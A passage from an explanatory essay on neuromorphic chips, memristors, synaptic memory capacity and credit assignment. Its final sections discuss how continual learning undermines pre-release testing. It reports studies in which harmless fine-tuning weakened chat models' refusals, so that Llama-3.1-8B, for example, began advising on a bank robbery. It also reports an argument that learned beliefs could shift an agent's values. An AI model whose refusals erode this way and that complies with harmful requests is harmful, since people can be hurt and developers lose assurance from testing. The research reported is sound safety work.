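*CLANE* uses the same learning method but puts the feature extractor on Loihi 2 as well, so one physical chip does all the processing. It recognises human actions in recordings from an event camera, which reports changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking full pictures. A spiking network first learned 38 actions through ordinary training on a graphics processor. The researchers then froze this network and moved it to the chip, which learned 12 more actions one after another.

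After ten clips of each new action, the system classified 70.4% of the test clips correctly. Two conventional feature extractors on the Jetson, both combined with the same learning method, were more accurate. One processed each clip frame by frame and reached 73.0%, but it used 427 millijoules per clip, over 100 times as much as Loihi 2's 3.78 millijoules, and took 16 times as long. The other processed the whole clip at once and reached 74.9%. It used 2.0 millijoules, about half as much as Loihi 2, but took nearly twice as long.

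The hundredfold saving therefore depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Loihi 2 may have a larger advantage on live video, where the second extractor would have to wait for a clip to finish or keep reprocessing overlapping stretches. For a recorded clip, though, a well-chosen conventional network was more accurate and more efficient.

*CLANE* also compares learning methods on features from the same spiking network. For the learning step alone, Loihi 2 used 95 times less energy than the Jetson running the same method. But streaming discriminant analysis on the Jetson reached 85.3% accuracy, and even a method that keeps one average for each action reached 74.3%. Neither method fits Loihi 2's local learning rules well. In this case, the restriction to local rules lowered accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

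### Backpropagation without a computer in the loop

Both Loihi 2 systems learn only in their final layer. In *The backpropagation algorithm implemented on spiking neuromorphic hardware*, Renner, Sheldon and colleagues (2024) used the first Loihi chip to train a hidden layer as well. Backpropagation is difficult on such a chip because errors must travel backwards through the network, while each synapse carries spikes in only one direction.

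Renner and colleagues added a second set of connections that run backwards and carry copies of the forward weights. Every update changes both copies, so they stay equal. To control the timing, they arranged 12 neurons in a ring and sent a single spike around it. As each neuron fires, it switches on particular layers for one time step. This brings the error signal and the matching activity to the same synapse at the same moment, so a simple Hebbian rule can make the weight change that backpropagation requires. Spikes cannot be negative, so the circuit strengthens and weakens synapses in separate steps.

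The network had 400 inputs, 400 hidden units and 10 outputs, with 164,000 forward weights. After 60 passes through the training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, it classified an average of 95.7% of the test images correctly. Training took 1.5 milliseconds and 0.6 millijoules per image. The chip was at least as accurate as an equivalent network on a graphics processor that handled a few images at a time, and used about a hundredth of the power. On pictures of clothing, which are harder to classify, the chip reached 79%, compared with 84.4% for a conventional network of the same size.

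The experiment shows that a neuromorphic chip can run the standard training method, despite objections that this was impossible. It does not demonstrate continual learning, because the chip trained repeatedly on the entire training set in random order, as a conventional network would. Renner and colleagues say that learning new classes without losing old ones needs further research.

The learning version also used more than 200 times as much energy per image as a reduced version that only classified images, which used 0.0025 millijoules. Renner and colleagues list a purpose-built chip from 2019 that learned the same digits with an alternative to backpropagation. It reached 98.1% accuracy and used less than a two-thousandth of the energy Loihi used per image while learning.

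### Memristors that learn

Loihi keeps its weights in digital memory. *Edge learning using a fully integrated neuro-inspired memristor chip* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a physical chip that stores its weights in memristors and includes the circuits for updating them. The chip works out only whether a weight should rise or fall, using the signs of the input, output and error. It then applies a pulse without checking the result, which avoids the slow corrections that memristors usually need.

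However, most of the chip's weights are trained elsewhere and then loaded. According to Zhang, Chu and Li's (2024) commentary on the work, *A Fully-Integrated Memristor Chip for Edge Learning*, the chip's larger memristor array holds 78,400 of these weights, and only the smaller array, with 1,000 weights, learns on the chip. In one demonstration, the chip controlled a small car that follows a light. The chip's developers trained the controller on dark scenes using conventional hardware, and the chip then adjusted the last layer for bright ones.

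The review *Hafnium-Based Ferroelectric Post-Moore Electronics* reports that on-chip learning raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 8.4%, which is no better than guessing, to 92.3%, with 35 times less energy than a digital accelerator. Only the last layer had to learn, which makes the rise seem less dramatic.

In *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026) trained both layers of a small network on up to 8,064 physical memristors, using two for each weight. Its task was to distinguish four kinds of bear using 32 features from a conventional network pretrained on ImageNet.

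Weak pulses that can only lower a memristor's conductance can still move a weight in both directions, because the weight is the difference between two memristors' conductances. If the conductances are 0.7 and 0.3, the weight is 0.4. Lowering the first to 0.6 reduces the weight to 0.3, while lowering the second to 0.2 instead raises it to 0.5. These pulses used 460 times less energy than the usual method of setting a memristor and checking it.

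Two learning rules that need no backward pass reached 89.5% and 89.6% accuracy on memristors, compared with 90.0% for backpropagation on the same devices and 93.8% for an equivalent network in software. The trained networks kept their accuracy for at least a month, which is encouraging because memristors drift easily.

In these two-layer experiments, the memristors stored and changed the weights, while a conventional computer emulated the network's multiplications. In a separate one-layer experiment, the memristors did the multiplications too, and accuracy averaged 69.5%, against 93.3% in software. Moving the multiplications back to software made little difference, so imprecise weight updates are a more likely cause of the gap. A memristor can also take only a limited number of update pulses before it needs resetting to a high conductance. This limit hardly affects a single round of training,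 but it would be a problem for a system that learned continuously.

*M2RU* by Zyarah and Kudithipudi (2026) presents a memristor design intended for continual learning from the start. The design stores a random selection of old examples in compressed form and replays them during later training. To limit wear, it changes only some of the weights at each update. Zyarah and Kudithipudi report accuracy within 5% of software on sequences of image tasks. They also project a memristor lifetime of 12.2 years for the circuit design, but nobody has tested this by running a chip for years.

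### The dispute over odour learning

An early experiment on the first Loihi led to a published dispute about what the system had learned. In *Rapid online learning and robust recall in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit*, Imam and Cleland (2019) modelled a network on the olfactory bulb, the part of a mammal's brain that first processes smells. The network received readings from 72 gas sensors in a wind tunnel and learned ten gases in sequence, from one sample of each. After each gas, the system added five new neurons for every sensor, for a total of 3,600 across the ten gases. Neurons that had learned a gas stopped changing, so later learning could not overwrite what they had learned.

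Imam and Cleland tested the spiking network on the same samples, with 60% of the readings replaced by random values to imitate interference from other smells. Over a few cycles of activity, the network restored the original patterns and identified all ten gases. A conventional seven-layer network needed 3,000 noisy samples of each gas to do as well. After learning toluene and then acetone, the conventional network could no longer recognise toluene, while the spiking network recognised both.

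Dennler, van Schaik and Schmuker (2023) repeated parts of the study and challenged its conclusions in *Limitations in odour recognition and generalisation in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit*. Their first objection was that gas sensors drift over time and the recordings were made in batches over nine months, one gas after another, so the state of the sensors could reveal which gas was about to be released. The network identified toluene just as well from readings taken five seconds before the gas was released.

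Dennler and colleagues also objected that the test used altered copies of the training samples. With 60% of the readings replaced, about 29 of the 72 stay the same. An eight-line Python program that counted matching readings did at least as well as the network. When they tested the network on a separate recording of the same gas, it failed. After they corrected for drift, it failed even without added noise.

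In a published reply, Moyal, Imam and Cleland (2024) argued that the drift did not affect their findings, because they had taken one recording of each gas and added their own noise. They also showed that the Python program always chose one of the ten gases, so it identified 100 random patterns as known gases. When they added 1 to every reading in the original samples, the program got all ten wrong. With a better measure of similarity and a minimum threshold, its success rate on the original benchmark was 8.2%.

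This shows that the program would make a poor gas detector. But Dennler and colleagues had offered the program as evidence that the test was too easy, and it still supports that point. Moyal and colleagues also accept that the network does not recognise a gas from a separate release. They explain that each release reaches the scattered sensors in different concentrations. An earlier processing stage, which they had left out, would, they say, help to correct for this. In the original study, the network had generalised somewhat to readings from other moments of the same release.

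The network stored ten patterns on a physical chip without forgetting the earlier ones, which is a modest form of continual learning. But there is no evidence that it could recognise a gas on a second exposure, a serious gap for a system meant to learn smells.

### The gap to language models

The object learner has 384,000 trainable connections (1,280 × 300). Renner and colleagues' network has 164,000 forward weights, and the part of Zhang and colleagues' chip that learns has 1,000 weights. The largest language models have about a trillion weights, roughly 2.6 million times as many as the object learner.

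The tasks differ even more. All of these systems sort inputs into a short list of categories, and the researchers supply the right answers during learning. A language model has to produce long stretches of text or code, often with no single right answer. It can also learn a new category from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. Hajizada and colleagues note that models that do this are too large for most small devices and have to reprocess the examples for every query. Their chip is better suited to a robot that must learn a few dozen objects on very little power than to replacing a language model.

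The experiments also haven't shown a chip revising its features while keeping what it learned from earlier tasks. The object, action and odour learners kept earlier knowledge by adding neurons and freezing old ones, but did not revise the features they relied on. The networks that trained a hidden layer used a fixed set of examples and did not have to learn new tasks afterwards. Byrnes's argument against frozen models concerns learners that keep building new concepts on earlier ones, which would require a chip to do both at once.

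## Which limits a change of hardware can move

The first conclusion of the argument for neuromorphic chips is that they would change what machines can learn. Whether this follows depends on which of four limits restricts learning now, because new hardware affects each very differently. Some problems are beyond any machine, and others are solvable but require too much computation. A network's weights may hold too few memories. Or its learning rule may not identify which connections caused an error, a difficulty researchers call the credit assignment problem.

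### One learning rule on two chips

Suppose a graphics processor and a neuromorphic chip run the same network with the same learning rule. They start with the same weights, receive the same inputs in the same order, round numbers the same way and use the same random numbers. Both compute the same change after each input, so their weights stay equal. After a billion updates, the two machines would have learned and forgotten exactly the same things.

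If two chips learn different things, at least one of these conditions must differ. For example, Loihi 2 was less accurate than the Jetson mainly because the researchers gave it a lower similarity threshold. Analog circuits add noise and small manufacturing differences, which Geoffrey Hinton accepts in exchange for efficiency in his proposal for "mortal computation". A digital computer can simulate both, but it cannot reproduce a particular noisy run.

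The hardest condition to meet outside a laboratory is keeping the inputs the same. A robot that takes ten times as long to update its weights may fall over before it can process the next input. Speed can therefore change what a machine learns even when the arithmetic is identical. But this difference comes from speed, so a faster conventional processor would remove it too.

### The claim that plastic networks exceed Turing machines

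One line of theory seems to contradict this. *The Super-Turing Computational Power of Plastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cabessa and Siegelmann, 2014) proves that networks with changing weights can compute more than any Turing machine. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with a fixed program and unlimited memory. It can compute anything an ordinary computer can, but it cannot solve some problems. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any given program, whether it will eventually stop.

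Earlier work had shown that a recurrent network is exactly as powerful as a Turing machine if its weights are fixed fractions. If the fixed weights are real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits without any pattern, the network is more powerful. Cabessa and Siegelmann show that plasticity gives the same extra power without such numbers. Letting some weights switch between two values, such as 0 and 1, is enough, and more elaborate kinds of plasticity add no more power.

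For example, suppose all possible programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and one weight in the network is 1 at step *n* if program *n* eventually stops and 0 if it does not. To find out whether program 50 stops, the network counts to step 50 and outputs the weight. This solves the halting problem, but only because something else worked out in advance which programs stop and set the weight accordingly.

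Cabessa and Siegelmann acknowledge that the network exceeds a Turing machine only if no Turing machine could compute the pattern of weight changes. Ordinary learning rules do not meet this condition. The spike-timing rule, for instance, calculates each change from the neurons' activity with a short formula, and a Turing machine given the same inputs could do the same calculation. Cabessa and Siegelmann place no restriction on how the weights change, and leave Hebb's rule and spike timing to future work.

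The logician Martin Davis had already objected to Siegelmann's earlier claim about real-valued weights. Davis (2002), in *Precision and Turing-computability*, argued that the weights are in effect inputs, so that "by allowing arbitrary inputs, she gets arbitrary outputs". The review *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) makes the same objection to an earlier version of the plastic model, from Cabessa and Siegelmann's *Evolving Recurrent Neural Networks are Super-Turing*. The weight changes arrive from outside as extra information, and neither the network's own computation nor feedback with a complex environment produces them. The review finds no evidence that anyone could physically build such a machine.

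Cabessa and Siegelmann suggest that nature could supply the necessary patterns, because the environment does not follow a program and quantum events are random. A random sequence is almost certainly one that no Turing machine could compute, but it contains no usable information about which programs stop. Adding a fair coin to a computer does not let it reliably solve problems that no Turing machine can solve. If nature did supply the answers, a network with fixed weights could receive them as ordinary inputs, so plasticity would not be the source of the extra power. The claim also seems hard to confirm by experiment, since a program can reproduce any finite record of weight changes by storing it.

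### Noise in analog networks

Noise prevents an analog chip from computing more than a Turing machine can, even though a voltage can in principle take any real value. In practice, every voltage is noisy. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, prove that even arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce analog networks, including networks of spiking neurons, to the power of finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states. This holds however long the networks run. A finite automaton cannot, for example, check whether a string of any length contains equal numbers of 0s and 1s, because a long enough string would require it to count higher than its states allow.

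Some kinds of noise are more damaging. Maass and Sontag show that a network with Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, cannot reliably tell whether a string begins with 0. Such noise can occasionally move the network from any state to any other, so the first symbol has less effect on the network's state as the string gets longer. Cabessa and Siegelmann accept that both results apply to plastic networks.

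These theorems remove the reason for expecting an analog chip to compute something that a digital one cannot. Analog chips can still be useful. Every real computer has finite memory, so even a laptop is a finite automaton, with an enormous number of states. Precision would be a problem even without noise. According to *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices*, the time needed to measure a physical quantity appears to grow exponentially with the number of binary digits. If each extra digit doubled the time, 50 extra digits would multiply it by about a quadrillion.

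### When lower costs make new systems practical

The case for neuromorphic chips is much stronger on energy use. Fetching a number from a separate memory chip typically takes a hundred or more times as much energy as multiplying it. Conventional processors compensate by using each weight many times per fetch.

Suppose that a conventional chip takes 100 units of energy to fetch a weight and 1 unit to use it. A single example then needs 101 units. A batch of 100 examples needs only one fetch, so it takes 100 + 100 = 200 units, or 2 per example. A neuromorphic chip, which stores the weight beside its circuits, might use 2 units for each fetch and fetch the weight again for every example, so each example would need 3 units. It would use about 1/34 as much energy as the conventional chip for a single example, but 50% more for the batch.

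When a system learns from a stream of experience, and each example must change the weights before the next one arrives, the processor has to handle examples one at a time instead of applying the same weights to a batch of a hundred. The large savings that researchers measured on Loihi 2 came from this kind of learning, in which each update is also too small to keep a graphics processor busy. Giving each user separate weights also limits batching, because examples from different users can't share the same weights.

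Saving energy can make a new kind of system practical if it brings energy use below a fixed limit. A coin-sized battery holds about 2,400 joules. A sensor that updates its weights once a second, at 10 millijoules per update, would drain it in under three days. At a hundredth of the energy per update, the battery would last about nine months if the rest of the sensor used very little. The sensor could then learn the normal vibrations of a remote bridge over several seasons, which the less efficient version could not do without a new battery every few days.

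The limit may also be financial. Steven Byrnes's argument against frozen models concerns learning that takes millions of updates. If an update to a large model cost one cent, a million updates would cost $10,000 for each user, which few people would pay. At a hundredth of the price, they would cost $100. Cheaper hardware could therefore change what machines learn in practice, even though conventional computers could learn the same things at greater expense. It would not help if the model learned nothing useful from the updates.

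### The hardware lottery

Cost also affects which ideas researchers try. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker argues that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to pursue ideas that do not suit them.

Such a lottery could be holding back local learning rules. Graphics processors are good at backpropagation on large batches and bad at sparse updates after every example. Local rules are therefore practical to test only on fairly small networks, and the poor results may discourage anyone from building hardware for larger ones. Backpropagation's best-known presentation dates from 1986, but deep networks took over image recognition only after 2012, once researchers had begun training them on graphics processors.

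The same history supports the reply that algorithms have to come first. Researchers discovered that backpropagation was a good learning rule without building a special chip. It already worked on small problems in the 1980s, and the engineers who later made graphics processors fast were mostly thinking about video games. A chip designer who does not yet know the right rule may build in the wrong one, as happened with the first BrainScaleS system, whose fixed spike-timing rule became its main shortcoming. Since identical arithmetic gives identical learning, researchers can test a new rule on a conventional computer first, though the test will run more slowly.

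Hooker's argument implies that the absence of large networks trained with local rules is not strong evidence that such networks would fail, because few people could afford to train them. But a rule that is too slow for a very large network can still be tested on a series of smaller ones. If only hardware has held the rule back, its results should keep up with backpropagation's as the networks grow, and that trend would be a good reason to build the chip.

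### How many memories bounded synapses can hold

Researchers discovered the third limit, memory capacity, when they tried to build a neuromorphic chip. In the early 1990s, a project led by D. Amit set out to use transistors to build an associative memory, a network that recalls a whole pattern from part of it. Fusi (2021), in *Memory capacity of neural network models*, recounts that new memories overwrote old ones so quickly that the network could store almost nothing. Theories from the 1980s had predicted that the number of memories would grow in proportion to the number of synapses, but they allowed synapses to become stronger or weaker without limit. Real synapses have a bounded range of strengths, and Fusi cites an estimate that biological ones have no more than 26 distinguishable strengths.

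The simplest bounded synapse is either weak or strong. Suppose each new memory assigns one of these strengths to every synapse at random, and each synapse takes on its assigned strength with probability *q*. A synapse that does so loses any information it held about earlier memories.

Immediately after the network stores a memory, a fraction *q* of its synapses carry it. Each later memory leaves a given synapse alone with probability 1 − *q*. After *t* later memories, the fraction that still carry the first one is *q*(1 − *q*)ᵗ, which is close to *q* × e^(−*qt*) when *q* is small. With *N* synapses, the signal is proportional to *N* times this fraction, while the noise from other memories is proportional to √*N*. The strength of the memory is the signal divided by the noise:

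strength = *q*√*N* × e^(−*qt*)

The network can detect the memory until its strength falls to about 1. Setting the formula equal to 1 and solving for *t* gives the lifetime:

*t* = ln(*q*√*N*) / *q*

Fusi, Drew and Abbott (2005), in *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories*, derive the same formula, with an extra term for how often potential changes occur. If *q* is 0.01 and the network has a million synapses, the memory starts with a strength of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 and lasts for ln(10)/0.01, or about 230, later memories. With a hundred million synapses, a hundred times as many, the initial strength rises to 100 but the lifetime only doubles, to about 460 later memories.

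These figures set the constants of proportionality to 1. Fusi and colleagues leave the constants out of this part because they want to know how the lifetime grows with the number of synapses, so 230 is not a prediction for any particular chip or brain. But the slow growth does not depend on the constants. Whatever constant multiplies the initial strength, a hundredfold increase in synapses adds the same 230 memories when *q* is 0.01.

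Changing *q* trades one problem for another:

| Chance of change, *q* | Initial strength, 1 million synapses | Lifetime, 1 million synapses | Lifetime, 100 million synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 7 memories | 9 memories |
| 0.01 | 10 | 230 memories | 460 memories |
| 0.0027 | 2.7 | 368 memories | about 1,200 memories |

The last row uses the value of *q* that makes memories last longest in a million synapses. Each memory is then barely detectable even when it is new. Weak memories also generalise badly. Fusi explains that a network whose memories are just above the threshold can recognise the exact inputs it learned but may not recognise degraded versions. At the other extreme, where *q* is 1, memories are strong but short-lived. If a potential change reaches each synapse every five seconds, Fusi and colleagues estimate that a million synapses would hold a memory for about 30 seconds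 and a billion for about a minute.

Synapses with more than two strengths can increase the number of memories a network holds. Fusi, citing a 2007 result by Fusi and Abbott, reports that using synapses with *m* levels increases the capacity by a factor of at most *m*². A network of memristors with 32 levels could therefore hold up to about 1,000 times as many memories as one whose memristors have two. But the capacity still grows only logarithmically with the number of synapses. The improvement also requires strengthening and weakening to balance almost exactly, which is difficult to achieve with memristors whose pulses have uneven effects.

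In *Efficient online learning with low-precision synaptic variables*, Benna and Fusi attribute many of the difficulties of on-chip learning to the poor memory capacity of low-precision weights. The problem is less pressing for an ordinary computer, whose large external memory can hold precise weights during learning. If the computer rounds the weights to two values only after learning, capacity can still be proportional to the number of synapses. A chip that stores only a few bits beside each circuit cannot keep precise weights while it learns, so this energy-saving design can make the memory limit worse.

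### Synapses with several timescales

A more complex synapse can relax the limit. In the cascade model of Fusi and colleagues, a synapse is still either weak or strong, but each strength has several hidden states. A newly strengthened synapse easily becomes weak again. If further memories also require strengthening, it moves into states that are progressively harder to reverse, which is a form of metaplasticity. A memory's initial strength and lifetime both grow roughly with √*N*, so a hundred times as many synapses make memories last about ten times as long.

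Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, improve on this with a synapse that works like a row of connected beakers. The liquid level in the first beaker is the synapse's weight. Strengthening the synapse adds liquid to this beaker, and weakening it removes some. The liquid then flows through a tube to the second beaker, then the third, and so on. Each beaker is twice as wide as the one before, and the tubes get narrower, so the levels in later beakers change much more slowly.

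The flow also goes backwards, which protects old memories. Suppose there are two beakers, with areas of 1 and 2, and 3 units of liquid are poured into the first. Its level rises to 3, then falls as liquid flows into the second, until both are at 1. If a later memory removes 1 unit from the first beaker, its level drops to 0, but liquid flows back from the second until both are at two thirds. The new memory changes the weight sharply at first, and the liquid stored from the old memory then partly restores it.

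In the full model, a memory fades roughly as 1/√*t* instead of exponentially. Its strength is about √*N*/√*t*, which falls to 1 when *t* is about *N*. Leaving aside constants and a logarithmic correction, a million synapses could retain a memory while storing around a million later ones, compared with 230 in the simple model. The number of beakers needed grows only with the logarithm of the lifetime.

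Benna and Fusi have also designed digital versions for neuromorphic chips. A 14-bit weight that moves one step at a time has 16,384 levels, so it can retain memories for a very long time, but each memory changes it very little. With a million synapses, a new memory's initial strength would be about 1,000/16,384, or 0.06, far too weak to detect. Benna and Fusi divide the 14 bits into seven pairs that change at different speeds, and give each pair one extra bit that records the direction of its recent changes. The synapse calculates its effective weight from these seven extra bits. This 21-bit synapse keeps the long timescale and makes new memories much stronger. A direct digital version of the beaker model would need 35 bits per synapse.

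The improvement comes from the design of the synapse, and a graphics processor could store and update the same 21 bits. A neuromorphic chip might do so with less energy. The extra bits would leave room for fewer synapses on the chip, but the much better growth in capacity could easily justify this in a large network.

The calculations also assume random, unrelated memories and an observer who can inspect every synapse. In real experience, similar things often arrive together, and this order can cause catastrophic forgetting. Fusi considers replaying stored examples the most efficient solution.

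Sparse activity also makes memories interfere much less with each other, though each one contains less information. If only 5% of neurons are active for each memory, and only synapses between two active neurons change, each memory alters 0.25% of the synapses. Spiking chips are well suited to sparse activity, but software can use it too.

### Finding the connections that caused an error

A network can have ample memory and still learn badly if its learning rule changes the wrong connections. For example, a simple network might have one input, one hidden unit and one output, connected in a chain. With an input of 1 and a first weight of 0.5, the hidden unit's activation is 0.5. The second weight is 2, so the output is 1. If the right answer is 3, the output is too low by 2.

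Backpropagation multiplies this error by the second weight to find how the first weight should change. The result is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4, before scaling by the learning rate, so the first weight should rise. If the second weight were −2 and the output were again too low by 2, the result would be 2 × (−2) × 1 = −4, and the first weight should fall.

A Hebbian rule at the first connection has access only to the input, 1, and the hidden activation, 0.5. These are the same in both cases, so the rule makes the same change in both, which must be wrong in one of them. Broadcasting the error to every synapse as a third factor does not help, because the error is also the same. The missing information is the sign and size of a weight elsewhere in the network.

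Reward can supply this information by trial and error, but slowly. Suppose a million synapses make small random changes of similar importance, and the network then receives one overall score. The combined effect of the other synapses is typically about 1,000 times as large as the effect of any one synapse, because 1,000 is the square root of a million. Averaging reduces this noise only with the square root of the number of trials, so it takes about a million trials to bring the noise down to the size of a single synapse's effect. A network with a trillion weights would need about a trillion trials. Backpropagation calculates every weight's contribution in a single backward pass.

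Other methods send each hidden neuron its own error signal. Renner and colleagues did this on the first Loihi chip by keeping a second copy of the weights to carry the error backward. A 2016 method by Lillicrap and colleagues, which Fusi cites as a more biologically plausible version of backpropagation, uses fixed random backward weights instead. In the example, a random backward weight of 0.5 would give a change of 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, which is too small but in the right direction. A negative weight would at first give a change in the wrong direction, but the forward weights tend to align roughly with the backward ones during training.

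Local rules have an advantage in hardware. Backpropagation has to store each layer's activations until the error signal returns to that layer, and in a deep network it stores the first layer's activations longest. A local rule can update a layer immediately and discard its activations. This reduces memory use and communication, which is mainly what neuromorphic chips are designed to do.

In experiments on small networks in 2025 and 2026, local learning rules slightly beat replay at learning new objects and nearly matched backpropagation on memristors, but in *CLANE* a local rule performed much worse than a less restricted method. Only the final layer was learning there, so restricting a rule to local signals can hurt performance even when no error has to travel through hidden layers.

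All three systems also relied on features from a network that researchers had already trained by conventional means. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a local rule could learn such features itself, let alone train a language model with billions of weights.

A neuromorphic chip can run backpropagation, as Renner and colleagues showed, and a graphics processor can run local rules. Credit assignment is therefore mainly an algorithmic problem, although hardware affects which solutions are practical. A more informative experiment would not need a neuromorphic chip. It would train networks of several sizes from scratch on the same text, some with a local rule and some with backpropagation, and check whether the performance gap between the two methods grows with network size.

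## Predicting the behaviour of a system that keeps learning

If the argument for neuromorphic chips is right, they would also change how far people can predict and constrain what machines have learned to do. Developers usually predict a model's behaviour by testing it before release. If the model keeps learning after release, the value of those tests depends on how much its weights change and whether anyone knows in advance what will change them.

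### Fixed weights, known data and unknown data

The mail filter from the first section has weights of 0.4 for an attachment and 0.6 for an unknown sender. While these weights stay fixed, a developer can predict everything the filter will do, because it has only four possible inputs, with scores of 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1. A language model has too many possible inputs to check, so developers can test only a sample. But if its weights also stay fixed, people use the same model that passed the tests.

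Now suppose the filter keeps learning, and the developer already has next week's messages and their correct scores. The developer can train a copy of the filter on them with the same training rule and see the result in advance. If all the messages were harmless attachments from known senders, the developer would see the forgetting described in the first section before the real filter let any fraud through. This prediction takes more computation than before, but there is no uncertainty about the outcome.

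In practice, next week's messages have not arrived. There are four kinds of message, and the right score for each may be 0 or 1, so the filter could learn from eight different examples. Ten examples could form 8¹⁰ different sequences, or about a billion. Many of these sequences lead to similar weights, but a fraudster could deliberately cause a bad outcome by sending harmless attachments for a week before the real attack.

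Continual learning mostly concerns this last situation, because if developers had the data in advance, they could train on it before release and then freeze the weights.

### How long a test result lasts

Suppose a developer tests a frozen model on 3,000 inputs, drawn independently from the kind it will meet in use, and finds no failures. If the model's true failure rate were *p*, its chance of passing every test would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%.

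This bound applies only to the weights that the developer tested. Suppose the model now updates its weights once a minute, and each update can alter its behaviour on at most one input in a million. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a month of updates can alter behaviour on at most 4.32% of inputs. If all of these became failures, the bound would rise from 0.1% to about 4.4%. The model may well have improved during the month, but the original tests can no longer rule out a failure rate that high.

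The calculation assumes that the mix of inputs stays the same, and "one in a million" is a rate for that mix. An attacker who looked for the altered inputs would find failures much more often. The assumed limit on each update is even harder to justify, because inputs share weights. In the mail filter, an update to the attachment weight changes the score of every message with an attachment. The object learner on Loihi 2 comes closer to meeting this limit, because a new prototype mainly affects the frames that match it better than they match any older one.

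Regular testing could keep the bound low, but only if the limit is reliable, because otherwise one update could make the earlier tests worthless. After 1,000 updates, or about 17 hours, the bound would rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, and another 3,000 tests without a failure would bring it back to 0.1%.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

A little more training can change a language model's behaviour considerably. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured how further training on harmless data affects these refusals. They produced 138 further-trained versions of eight open chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Most used LoRA adapters and only 1,600 training examples. In 84 of the 138, the share of harmful requests the model complied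 with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

For example, the original Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and helpful answers, it began its answer with advice on planning the robbery. It still refused after the same amount of training on school maths problems. Across seven of the models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs, with a median rise in harmful compliance of 22 points. Training all the weights instead of an adapter had a larger effect, raising Llama's harmful compliance from 0.7% to between 54% and 84%, depending on the dataset and the run.

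The results were also hard to predict from the model and the data. Cao and colleagues did each training run three times with different random choices. The three versions typically differed by 5 points in harmful compliance, and in one case by 26. Training on maths problems rarely weakened refusals, but it raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. To predict the result, a developer would have needed to know the random choices as well as the starting weights, the data and the learning rule.

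A system that learns during use would go through many rounds of training. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models on four harmless datasets in sequence, covering general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that a model failed to refuse. It rose from 2.1% before this training to an average of 36.7% over the four stages for a Qwen2.5 model, and from 3.2% to 44.2% for a Llama-3.1 model.

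Bach and colleagues traced much of the damage to the examples that required the largest weight changes. Many of these had a very short answer where the model would normally have written a long one, so their content did not reveal the danger. Leaving such examples out reduced the average attack success rates to 10.2% and 18.3%, still well above the original levels. Preventing a model from forgetting its tasks evidently does not always preserve its refusals. An older method that protects the weights most important for earlier tasks barely helped the Llama model, whose attack success rate averaged 40.2%.

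Even training on maths problems may not do so little harm in other experiments. In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained four models on the same collection of maths problems. An automatic classifier flagged between 52% and 80% of the models' answers to harmful prompts as unsafe. The models, training settings and scoring all differed from those of Cao and colleagues, and any of these differences could explain the discrepancy. Protecting both weights and activations reduced the figures to between 7% and 26%.

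Small early changes may not be a reliable guide to later ones either. Bach and colleagues cite earlier work that moved models' weights gradually away from their safety-trained values. Refusals held up at first, then collapsed abruptly. In some of Cao and colleagues' runs, though, much of the damage came early. A typical run that ended 22 points worse was already 9 points worse after an eighth of training.

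These studies used deliberate training runs on fairly small open models, and refusal is only one part of safe behaviour. A system that learned from conversations might change more slowly, or its developers might filter what it learned. But the experiments give reason to doubt that harmless experience will leave safety training intact.

### When a model's concepts change

One explanation for this kind of failure is that the model's concepts change. Safety training teaches a model to refuse what it classes as harmful at the time. If later learning changes what the model counts as harm, deception or a person, the same trained rule can produce different behaviour. For example, a request that the model once classed as help with a crime might come to look like ordinary research.

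In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Seth Herd (2025) argues that new beliefs can have this effect even if the agent's values stay the same. He compares it to a child who becomes vegetarian after realising that meat comes from killing animals. An AI agent might similarly conclude that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, and store that conclusion. It would then apply its trained concern for people very differently. Herd expects most of what an agent learns to be harmless, such as which folder a report belongs in. But he doubts that developers could neatly separate the lessons that change an agent's values in practice from the ones that make it useful.

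Cao and colleagues partly tested the idea. Before the further training, they fitted probes to each model. These are simple formulas that use a model's activations to estimate whether a request is harmful. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the further-trained versions at two positions in the text, the end of the request and the last token before the answer.

Probes applied at the end of the request separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before further training in all 138 versions, including those that complied with most harmful requests. Just before the answer, the median separation was 38% of the original in versions with weakened refusals and 87% in the others. One request was for tools that collect email addresses from websites. On a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 the average harmful one, the probe's score at the end of this request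 rose from 0.84 to 0.90 with further training. Just before the answer, it fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model complied.

These models apparently still distinguished harmful from harmless requests, but that distinction was less strongly linked to refusing. This is evidence against concept change as the cause of these particular failures. The wider argument could still hold, because a probe shows that information is present in the activations but not that the model uses it. The probes also did somewhat worse on requests from unfamiliar sources, keeping a median of 84% of their separation in the models with weakened refusals.

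More importantly, a short course of harmless training gives a model little reason to revise its concepts. Herd is concerned with agents that draw new conclusions from long experience, and a probe for harmful requests would not detect a new belief about who counts as a person. He suggests letting simple agents with memory form beliefs in simulated text environments, which researchers could do without waiting for more competent agents.

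### Frozen models with changing memories

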